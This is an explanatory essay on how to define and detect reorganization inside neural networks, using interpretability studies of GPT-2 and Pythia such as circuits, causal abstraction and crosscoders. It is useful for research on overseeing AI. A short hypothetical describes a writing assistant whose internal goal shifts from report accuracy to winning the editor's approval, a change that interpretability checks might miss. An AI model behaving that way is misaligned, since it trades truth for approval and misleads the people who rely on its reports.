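# What counts as cognitive reorganization in a neural network

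## What can change inside a network, and why does it matter?

In debates about AI safety, cognitive reorganization means a change in how a neural network produces its outputs, beyond any change in how good they are. The term appears in arguments over whether AI systems will change abruptly as they grow more capable. One of these is the argument for a sharp left turn, a predicted point at which a system's capabilities generalize far beyond its training while its alignment (roughly, its tendency to do what its developers intend) does not. Some people use "cognitive reorganization" to mean that a network comes to represent new things, and others to mean that it solves old problems by a new method, pursues something different, or just suddenly succeeds where it used to fail.

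One unfinished sentence can introduce most of the vocabulary needed to tell these apart: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". An English speaker would continue with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object (the receiver) and John is the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained much of how GPT-2 small does the task, which has been a standard test case ever since.

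### Weights, activations and checkpoints

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-2 small has about 124 million of them. The network splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, and passes the lists through twelve layers in turn. Each layer uses the lists to calculate something, then adds the result to them. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Replacing "Mary" with "Anna" in the text changes the activations but not the weights.

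Each layer of GPT-2 small contains twelve attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. A head at the last word, "to", compares that position with every earlier one, divides its attention among them, and copies information mainly from the positions with the largest shares. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Across 100,000 sentences of the John and Mary type, Wang and colleagues found that the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

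Training sets the weights. The developers start from random values, run the network on a stretch of text and compute a loss, L, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. If "Mary" gets a probability of 49%, the loss on that token is −ln(0.49), or about 0.71. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and the training program moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

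new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the update. Updating all the weights once in this way is called a gradient step. Ordinary training doesn't add heads or layers, so a reorganization must be a change in what the existing parts compute.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, or one released version of a model. Developers often publish only the last checkpoint. The Pythia models, a family of open language models, are an important exception for this subject because each comes with 154 checkpoints from a training run of 143,000 steps, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

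### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A reader can't interpret a list of 768 numbers on its own, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or situation that the network represents. They usually model a feature as a direction. If the 768 numbers are the coordinates of a point, a sentence in which Mary is the receiver shifts the point in the same direction, whatever else the sentence contains.

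Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this picture on GPT-2 small. They averaged the activations over all sentences in which a given name was the receiver, subtracted the average over all sentences, and took what was left as the direction for that receiver. They did the same for the subject's name and for the order in which the two names appear. For the example sentence this gives

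activation ≈ overall average + (receiver is Mary) + (subject is John) + (John comes first)

where each bracket stands for a direction. To turn the receiver into Anna, one subtracts Mary's direction and adds Anna's. The reference for such an edit is a network that receives the activations of a real Anna sentence, and the edited network gave the same answer as the reference in more than 80% of cases. For the subject's name the test had little force, since leaving the activations alone mostly gave the reference answer too.

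This method can find only features that somebody has thought to name. The same is true of a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads one property from a network's activations. To build one for "John is the repeated name", a researcher collects sentences, labels each by whether that statement is true of it, and fits a formula that predicts the label from the activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is present in the activations, but later layers may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends treating a probe's success as a hypothesis that needs an intervention to confirm it.

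A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a tool that learns a dictionary of features from the activations of one network. The reason for wanting such a dictionary is a hypothesis called superposition: a network can represent far more features than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once, so single coordinates rarely correspond to single features. The autoencoder takes an activation a and computes a strength f for every entry in the dictionary, setting negative values to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the entries' directions, and its training minimizes

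(squared distance between a and its reconstruction) + λ × (sum of all the strengths f)

The penalty λ pushes most strengths to zero, so each activation is represented by a short list of active features. One widely used dictionary for GPT-2 small has 24,576 entries for activations with 768 dimensions.

Such dictionaries lose information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The labels on the entries can also mislead. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 John and Mary sentences to find which dictionary features were active when it failed. The network got 79.7% right. An answer counted as correct only if the next word the network produced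 was the receiver's name, a stricter rule than Wang and colleagues' comparison of two names. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when John was handing over "the keys", and the network failed on 42 of those 45 sentences.

When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature from the activations, the number of correct answers on the 45 sentences fell from three to two. The feature's association with failure therefore doesn't show that the wrong sense of "keys" is the cause. Several other features were almost as strongly associated with failure, so a group of them may still cause it together. A plain classifier on the raw activations, with no dictionary, predicted failure just as well.

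### Circuits, algorithms and readout

Features describe what a network represents at some point in its calculation. A circuit is the subset of its components and connections that carries out a given task. Wang and colleagues found the circuit for the John and Mary task by replacing one head's contribution with the contribution it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names, then measuring how far Mary's lead over John shrank. They started with the heads that acted directly on the answer and worked back to the heads that fed into them. The resulting circuit included 26 of the network's 144 heads, which kept 87% of Mary's lead when all the other heads were held at an average output.

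The task depends mainly on three groups of heads. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that record to steer the name mover heads' attention away from John. The name mover heads then attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output.

The algorithm is the procedure that the circuit carries out, described without reference to the circuit's components. Here it has three steps: list the names so far, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Other heads, or a person with a pencil, could carry out the same algorithm.

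Readout is the way later computation turns a represented property into an answer or action. GPT-2 small represents which name is repeated, and its readout avoids that name. A different readout could use the same information to produce "John", the correct answer to "Who gave away the drink?" In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small on sentences that put the subject's name in the receiver's place, like "Mark gave flowers to Mark". They traced the resulting errors to altered heads within the original circuit and found no new mechanism. This result is compatible with a changed readout, but it does not show that the underlying features stayed the same.

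### What an interpretability finding looks like

An interpretability finding is a claim about the internals of a particular checkpoint, supported by measurement or intervention. One example is that in GPT-2 small, heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10 copy the receiver's name to the output. Some findings are stronger claims than others. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates three questions: whether a network encodes a property, which researchers can answer with a probe; whether a component causes a behaviour, which requires an intervention; and which algorithm produces the behaviour from the input, which requires circuit analysis.

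Wang and colleagues' account answers the most demanding of these, and it yields predictions. If the network detects the receiver by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the network ranked John above Mary 23% of the time. In a control with an extra mention of John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. The account is also incomplete. When they disabled all the name mover heads at once, Mary's lead fell by only 5%, because backup heads that had been doing something else took over the copying. A deliberate search found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full network very differently. The study also barely examined the MLPs.

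These findings all concern one set of weights. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads acting directly on the answer do not attend to the two names at all. A head's role can also change during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that most circuit research examines a model at the end of its initial training, whereas companies keep training the models they deploy. In one small Pythia model, they found a head that began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion, while the model continued to do the task.

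Changes inside a network matter because researchers hope to use findings about its internals to check it for deception or other dangerous reasoning that its outputs might not reveal. They make those findings on the checkpoints they have. If a more capable successor works differently inside, the findings may no longer hold, and a probe or circuit diagram carried over from the old model could reassure researchers about a mechanism that the new one no longer uses.

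### Four meanings of reorganization

How serious that is depends on what changes. "Reorganization" can mean any of the following:

1. New features: the network comes to represent a property that it did not represent before.
2. A rerouted or replaced algorithm: the network does a task through different components, or by a different procedure.
3. A changed goal representation: an internal state that encodes an outcome, and causes the system to select actions that bring it about, comes to encode a different outcome.
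4. Abrupt function change from smooth weight change: the weights move a little at a time, yet what the network can do changes suddenly.

These can occur together, but none requires the others, as the John and Mary task shows.

Suppose further training gives GPT-2 small a feature for whether the store sells alcohol. The feature gradually improves the model's predictions about what comes later in the story, such as whether anyone asks Mary her age. The circuit that picks out Mary works as before, and no ability appears suddenly.

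A network's algorithm can change while its features and answers stay the same. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a network with one layer and two heads on a simplified version of the task, and it reached perfect accuracy without GPT-2's chain of steps. One head's output lies close to the sum of the two names' directions, Mary + John, and the other's lies close to the difference, Mary − John. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels John and leaves Mary. The task used only six names, and every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the perfect accuracy is weak evidence about harder cases. If GPT-2 small drifted from its own procedure to this one, it could still represent the same names and positions, and an observer who saw only the answers would notice no change. Whether the two procedures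 count as different algorithms depends on how finely one describes them, since both in some sense rule out the repeated name.

The example has to be extended to cover goals, because a network can finish a sentence without having a goal, and nothing in the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe encodes an outcome to bring about. Suppose a writing assistant is built on such a network. It represents both whether a report is accurate and whether the editor will approve it, and the representation of accuracy controls which words it selects. After further training, the representation of approval controls them instead. The assistant has gained no feature, and it still identifies who received the drink by eliminating the repeated name. It writes "Mary" under either goal as long as the editor wants the truth about the drink.

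A gradual change inside a network can abruptly change its function if the margin between its top two answers is small. Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small on sentences that ended in random names. After three passes through the data, the model completed the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to" with a logit of 21.70 for "Mary" and 21.40 for "Elizabeth", which made Mary only about 1.35 times as likely. Suppose each later checkpoint slightly weakens the same heads and reduces the gap by another 0.2. Mary would lead by 0.1 at the next checkpoint and trail by 0.1 at the one after, so the result of a test that scores only the top answer would go from right to wrong.

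## When do two networks count as working in the same way?

A network has reorganized if it no longer works in the same way as before, so anyone who makes that claim needs a standard of sameness. Researchers use four standards, comparing two networks' outputs, their representations, the circuits that do a task, or the algorithms those circuits carry out. The two networks may be separately trained models or two checkpoints of one model. These standards often give different results for the same pair.

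Comparing outputs is the easiest check, but networks can produce the same outputs with different algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers (networks of the same general design as GPT-2) that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Some sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, ..., 10. Others look for duplicates, since ten numbers from that range must include every number if none repeats. All the networks are right more than 96% of the time, and you can't tell from their scores which ones sort.

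Two networks can have the same representations but different outputs. Suppose someone copies GPT-2 small and swaps the entries for "Mary" and "John" in the final conversion to logits. Every activation before that step is the same as in the original, but the copy predicts "John" instead of "Mary" as the recipient of the drink.

The opposite mismatch arises because a network can store the same information along different axes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy network that outputs 1 only if two input bits are both 1. It stores the bits in two neurons, but in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees, so the input (1, 0) appears as roughly (0.94, −0.34) and (0, 1) as (0.34, 0.94). Each neuron therefore holds a mixture of the two bits, and rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees separates them. Someone who compared this network neuron by neuron with an untilted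 one would find a difference that doesn't affect the calculation. A better comparison measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's.

Circuit overlap can be misleadingly high or low. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and the John and Mary task, from five language models. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. With one discovery method, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, largely because they contained the same MLPs, and removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. When two discovery methods were applied to the same network and task, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 0.23. Networks can also share an algorithm without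 sharing a circuit. Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models use more components for the John and Mary task but appear to follow the same procedure.

### Causal abstraction

Comparing algorithms requires a way to tell whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a complicated one, provides a test. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task about two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise.

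One begins by writing the proposed algorithm as a high-level causal model, which consists of variables and rules for calculating them:

P = (the first pair matches)

Q = (the second pair matches)

answer = (P equals Q)

The next step is to map these variables to parts of the network. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer correspond to P and the other four to Q. In the map, the activations of the first four neurons that occur when the first pair matches count as "P is True".

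The test is an interchange intervention. It uses two inputs, the base and the source, and works out what the answer to the base would be if one variable had the value it takes on the source. If the base is triangle, triangle; triangle, square, then P is True and Q is False, so the answer is False. If the source is square, triangle; triangle, triangle, then P is False and Q is True, so the answer is also False. When P takes its value from the source and Q keeps its value from the base, both are False and the algorithm's answer becomes True.

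The researcher then does the same thing to the network. She runs it on the source, records the activations of the four neurons that correspond to P, runs it on the base, and overwrites those four neurons with the recorded values before the calculation continues. If the network now outputs True, its output matches the algorithm's for this intervention. Neither input alone would have produced that output, so the match is evidence that these neurons carry P and that later layers use it as the algorithm does.

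With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, hence 6,561 combinations of base and source for P and as many for Q. Replacing both variables from separate sources gives another 531,441. The handmade network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. For trained networks, where agreement is usually partial, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (interventions on which network and algorithm agree) / (interventions tried)

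If the base and the source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing, and this number is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. The full test is stricter because it also compares them under conditions that no input would produce.

Training rarely confines a variable to its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore searches for a rotation of the activations that puts the algorithm's variables in separate coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the same idea to the language model Alpaca and matched each variable to a linear subspace of the rotated activations.

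### How much relabelling to allow

A rotation changes the coordinates used to describe a network's activations but not what the network computes, so a definition of reorganization should ignore it. The definition can't ignore every reversible transformation, though. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible function, however complicated, may map activations to an algorithm's variables, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. One of the assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations then still contain all the information in the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variables itself, whether or not the network ever does.

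Experiments confirmed this on Pythia-type models with random, untrained weights. These models can't do the John and Mary task, but with a flexible map they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on it. If that accuracy were enough to show that a network carries out an algorithm, no network could stop carrying one out, and nothing would count as a reorganization.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do, but some networks seem to encode some properties non-linearly. If a property moved from a straight direction to a curved surface in activation space and later layers could still read it as well as before, a linear test would make it look as if the network had lost the property. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, but they found that as training progressed, simpler and simpler maps were enough for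 a perfect score on the John and Mary task. This suggests that a map's complexity is worth reporting, because it distinguishes the trained network from the random one when accuracy doesn't.

### Several algorithms can fit one network

Even strict maps don't guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This can be built from simpler operations in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They counted 56 formulas for it that were at most three operations deep.

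Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to test two candidate algorithms on the network. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 distinct ways to map them onto its neurons with a perfect fit. When they started from circuits instead, they found 85 parts of the network that each computed the function without error, and these had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average. The median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

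These networks and their tasks are tiny, and networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model uses the same neurons for many more things, which might reduce the number of valid explanations much further. Nobody has shown that it does, though, and a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone. They also point out that uniqueness may not matter for some purposes, since an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of an intervention is useful even if other explanations are also valid.

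If one team finds algorithm A in an early checkpoint and another finds algorithm B in a later one, the network may not have changed, because both algorithms may fit both checkpoints. The way researchers score circuits adds to the risk of wrongly inferring a change. They usually replace the signals from the rest of the network and measure how closely the output matches the original. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had found for the same task. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better standard score reproduced the network's answers less well on new prompts.

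So it is sounder to test the description that was valid for the old checkpoint on the new one. Deriving a fresh description of each checkpoint and comparing the descriptions is a mistake.

### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

Sun and Toneva, who built the sorting and counting networks, try to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, so they compare whole families of networks rather than single explanations.

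To approximate such a family, they start from one network and alter components outside its circuit for the task. These components don't contribute to the behaviour, so each altered version should still follow the same algorithm. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network, using the linear kind of similarity described above. In each of n rounds they make this comparison once from each network's side and add a point whenever the network's own variant is at least as close. With s points in total,

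congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two networks belong to the same family, each network's own variant is no more likely to be its closer match than the other network's variant. Each comparison then has even odds, so s is near n and congruity is near 1. If each network always resembles its own variant more, s is 2n and congruity is 0. In 100 rounds, an s of 157 out of a possible 200 would give a congruity of 0.43.

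Sun and Toneva checked the measure on networks whose procedures were known. They wrote six procedures for lists of ten numbers by hand, four that sort and two that count, and translated each into a transformer. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer, with different architectures and weights but the same procedure. Congruity was high between variants of the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. The measure therefore distinguished networks that no accuracy test would have separated.

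They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on the John and Mary task. Earlier circuit studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. The congruity scores matched this division, averaging 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. Pythia-160M counted as equivalent to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 17 times as large. If that holds up, a researcher could study the small model and apply the result to the large one, at least for this task.

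There are reasons for caution. Models in one family share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar whether or not they use the same algorithm. Two of the Pythia models were also unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. The variants depend on knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and Geng and colleagues found circuit discovery unreliable. A given congruity value also doesn't mean the same thing in every setting. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 predicting the next word with GPT-2 naming parts of speech, congruity was 0.48, higher than the average among four sorting procedures.

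Sun and Toneva also proved how far similar representations can support a conclusion about algorithms. They measure the distance between two interpretations by how far an implementation of one can lie from the nearest implementation of the other. Leaving out the assumptions and grouping the smaller terms, the result is

distance between interpretations ≤ distance between representations + spread of each interpretation's implementations + errors

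Very different networks can fit a coarse description of an algorithm, so similar representations are good evidence for a shared algorithm only if the description is fairly detailed.

### How much networks differ anyway

Two networks, or two measurements of one network, can differ for reasons unrelated to reorganization. For example, a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features that depends partly on its random starting weights. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that dictionaries trained on identical data from different starting weights share only about 30% of their features. A researcher who trained a new dictionary for each checkpoint could therefore find that about 70% of the features had no counterpart, even if the checkpoints were identical. To avoid this, researchers can apply a single dictionary to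 both checkpoints or train a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary from both at once.

Training also depends on chance. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, 29 steps of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Using the same dictionary for every checkpoint, they listed the 10,000 strongest pairs of features, one in layer 14 and one in layer 22, that were strongly active on the same texts. About 300 of these pairs differed between the original model and a fine-tuned one. About 185 differed between two fine-tuned models trained with different seeds but otherwise identically, so changing the seed made more than half as much difference as the apparent effect of fine-tuning. Rebuilding the list for the same model on a different type of processor changed it about as much as changing the seed did.

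The distances between such reruns form a noise baseline. Every model trained with supervised fine-tuning was further from the original than any two reruns were from each other, and Chen and colleagues found the same when they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. The result was ambiguous for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of four runs exceeded the baseline after 12 steps, only one did after 29 steps, and three did after 60. After a light course of reinforcement learning, the model had improved at its task, but its distance from the original didn't exceed the baseline. Chen and colleagues call that a non-detection and not proof that nothing changed, because a change shared by all the runs could still be no larger than the differences between them.

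A few reruns can't establish much by themselves. If fine-tuning changed the model no more than a rerun does, the original would statistically be one more run, and the probability of it being the odd one out among k + 1 models could be as high as 1/(k + 1). Four runs therefore can't give a p-value below 1/5, however large the effect, and reaching the customary 5% would take 19 runs. Comparing two methods takes fewer. At 29 steps, all four supervised runs had moved further from the original than any of the four preference runs. If the two methods were interchangeable, a separation this complete would have a probability of at most 1 in 35. A large model that its developer trains only once has no such baseline.

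The distance between two networks can exceed the baseline even when both use the same algorithm. Chen and colleagues intervened on the features involved in the shifted pairs and found that these features affected the model's output, but they got inconsistent results on whether the features' role was specific to the fine-tuned model. They claim only that fine-tuning displaces the pattern of activity, not that it changes the mechanism.

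### A working definition

A change is a reorganization at a given level of description if a description that was valid before the change fails after it, even allowing for relabelling and run-to-run noise.

A researcher could test whether a network still uses the three-step procedure for the John and Mary task, which crosses out the repeated name. She would express the procedure as a causal model, find a linear map to the earlier checkpoint, and confirm that interchange interventions agree. She would then try the same map on the later checkpoint. If it fails but a new linear map restores the agreement, the features have only moved. If no linear map restores it, and the drop in accuracy is larger than reruns of the same training produce, the network has reorganized at the level of the algorithm. An old description may keep fitting by accident, as the second algorithm did in Méloux and colleagues'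 network, so failing the test is stronger evidence that the algorithm changed than passing it is that the algorithm stayed the same.

Whoever applies the definition still has to make several choices. The most important is the level of description, because we can't say whether a network has reorganized without specifying it. At the coarsest level, the whole network is a single step from input to output, and it reorganizes only if its outputs change. At the finest level, the description lists every weight, and each gradient step is a reorganization. Between these, the same event can count as a reorganization at one level but not at another. For example, when the head in a small Pythia model stopped copying names while the model went on doing the task, the claim "this head copies the name" became false, but "some component copies the name" may have stayed true.

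One must also decide how large a failure counts. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) measured how important each connection in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, was for 64 kinds of addition problem with different numbers of digits. Sun treated two kinds as sharing a circuit if their rankings of connections correlated above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 belonged to one family. At 0.6 there were roughly five families, and as the threshold approached 1, each kind formed its own. A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the data can therefore report almost any number of circuits. The choice of inputs also matters, because a description tested only on one-digit sums may fail on longer ones even if the network has not changed.

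Finally, which differences count as noise depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what a training method does to networks in general should discount any difference that a rerun with a different seed would also produce. A developer who wants to know whether last month's probe still works on the checkpoint she is about to release should discount only measurement errors, such as those from retraining the dictionary, because a change caused by the seed is as real for her as any other.

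## When are features new, and when have they only moved?

Researchers who compare two checkpoints of a network often find a feature in the later one that they can't find in the earlier one. Suppose a dictionary trained on a late checkpoint of GPT-2 small has an entry for stores that sell alcohol, and a dictionary trained on an earlier checkpoint has none. This could have happened in four ways:

1. The feature is new. Nothing in the earlier activations separated liquor stores from other stores, beyond what the individual words give away.
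2. The feature was weak. The same direction was there, but it shifted the activations only slightly, and training amplified it.
3. The feature moved. The earlier checkpoint encoded the property along a different direction or in a different layer, which is relocation.
4. The tool improved. The earlier activations separated the stores just as well, but the earlier dictionary had no single entry for the difference.

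Only the first of the four cases adds something to what the network represents. Researchers can't distinguish the four cases by comparing separately trained dictionaries, because these differ even when trained on the same checkpoint, so they use crosscoders instead.

### How a crosscoder compares checkpoints

A crosscoder receives the activations that every checkpoint produces on the same piece of text. It multiplies each checkpoint's activation by a separate set of encoder weights, adds up the results and sets low values to zero. This gives a single list of strengths f, one per feature, which all the checkpoints share. Each checkpoint c also has its own decoder, which assigns a direction d(i,c) to every feature i. The crosscoder rebuilds the checkpoint's activation from the shared strengths and these directions:

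rebuilt activation at c = f(1) × d(1,c) + f(2) × d(2,c) + ... + a constant

Training minimizes

(squared distance between each activation and its rebuilt version, summed over checkpoints) + λ × (sum of f(i) × ‖d(i,c)‖ over all features and checkpoints)

where ‖d(i,c)‖, the decoder norm, is the length of the direction. Without the norm in the second term, the crosscoder could escape the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. If a checkpoint lacks a feature, a long direction there raises the penalty and spoils the reconstruction, so training shortens it towards zero. The decoder norm therefore serves as a measure of how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint. The angle between a feature's directions at two checkpoints indicates whether it has moved.

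Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, checked this measure with probes. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. The probes' errors fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87, so in their crosscoder a low norm usually meant that the property was hard to read from the activations.

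### What appears during pretraining

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, using 32 checkpoints of each. Most features followed one of two courses. The first group existed before training began, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. A network with random weights can have features because it turns different tokens into different activations, so some directions happen to mark particular tokens. The second group was nearly absent until about step 1,000 and then grew, some features abruptly and others gradually. Such features emerged at the same point in two Pythia models with other random seeds and in a GPT-2 model from Stanford.

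Before the onset, the network was mostly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Features for the preceding token appeared next, mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model that has read "Mary Smith" predict "Smith" after a later "Mary", mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features, those that peaked later tended to be more complex, but the correlation was only 0.31, and a language model rated the complexity.

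Most features lasted once they formed. They exceeded a minimum norm at over 60% of the checkpoints. About a third of the checkpoints precede step 1,000, so that is nearly all of the rest.

The evidence that features move is less clear. Ge and colleagues found that the directions of the late-forming features before step 1,000 were almost at right angles to their directions afterwards, which they call a drastic turn. But these features barely existed before step 1,000, and the direction of a vector with almost no length may mean little, so part of the apparent turn could be the features forming. The slower rotation after step 1,000 is better evidence that features move, because the features were present throughout.

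The dictionary produced some of the apparent births and deaths of features. Three entries in the largest crosscoder all responded to long passages of repeated text, and each appeared suddenly, lasted for a while and vanished as another took over. When Ge and colleagues varied the dictionary's size from 6,144 to 98,304 entries, larger dictionaries divided this concept among more entries, yet exactly one of them was active at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000. The network seems to have kept one feature and gradually changed when it was active. Using sparse autoencoders, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report in *The Birth of Knowledge* that features emerge at clear thresholds in training time and model size. Such a threshold can mark where a feature forms or where a dictionary begins to pick it out.

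### From particular words to grammatical categories

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked which features a network uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They trained a crosscoder on checkpoints of Pythia-1B taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. These checkpoints span a rapid improvement in the model's accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens.

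For each feature, the researchers estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then divided the feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all three. A feature for the singular noun "woman" had 55% of its effect at the first checkpoint, 10% at the second and 34% at the third. For a feature that responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers", the shares were 2%, 68% and 30%. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had no effect at the first checkpoint and 82% of its effect at the last. Overall, detectors for grammatical categories replaced detectors for particular words or fragments, and the turnover continued after accuracy had levelled off.

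These shares measure use, though, and a feature can exist without being used. The feature for "reactions" may have been present at 1 billion tokens without yet affecting the choice of verb, in which case only the readout changed. Bayazit and colleagues also labelled the features by reading the texts that activated them most, which they acknowledge is partly subjective.

In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, the most important agreement features overlapped more between languages at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, especially among languages in Latin script. Bayazit and colleagues describe language-specific features merging into shared ones. If a single detector replaces separate English and French detectors for the same construction, we can call it a new feature or a relocation of the two old ones, depending on whether we count "English relative pronoun" and "relative pronoun" as the same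 property.

### Features that exist before the outputs show them

Some researchers date a feature by when the model starts to give the right answers. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, show why this can give too late a date. A token's logit is the product of the final activation h and that token's row w in the unembedding matrix, the table of weights that converts activations to logits. Between two checkpoints, the logit changes by

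Δh × w + h × Δw + Δh × Δw

so it can rise because the activation changed, because the matrix changed, or both. The matrix is part of the readout, and it has to be learned too.

By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe on its final activations could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the model must choose between "is" and "are", but the model's own answers were still at chance. The probe hadn't merely memorized nouns, because prompts with the same noun never appeared in both its training and test data, and a probe given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance.

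He and colleagues also tried decoding early activations with later matrices. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B chose the right verb 80% of the time with the matrix from that step and 92.5% with the final one. But accuracy fell to 57% when they rotated the final matrix to line up with the earlier one before decoding, so the swap is weaker evidence than the probe that the answer was already in the early activations.

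To find out when the matrix itself developed, He and colleagues trained a crosscoder on its rows instead of on activations. In three Pythia models, the matrix reorganized most between steps 512 and about 1,600, close to the onset that Ge and colleagues found in the middle layers. Much of the crosscoder's design came from that earlier study, so the two results aren't fully independent. But probes that use no dictionary point to the same period. By step 1,000, the rows in Pythia-160M separated all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals.

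The crosscoder was less reliable for tracking individual features. In Pythia-1B, it classified 24% of the matrix's features as early ones that decayed. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%. Any estimate of how many early features a network lost would therefore depend heavily on which checkpoints the researcher included.

The delay between representing a property and expressing it also depends on the training setup. When He and colleagues raised the learning rate of only the unembedding matrix in small models with 31 million weights, its features peaked earlier and the gap between probe and output closed sooner. The final losses differed by less than 0.06, although each model was trained only once. Two training runs could therefore show the same ability at different times and end up almost equally good.

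### Why shared features can look new

More seriously, the standard crosscoder's penalty can shrink a feature's direction to exactly zero even in a model that has the feature. This flaw matters most when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

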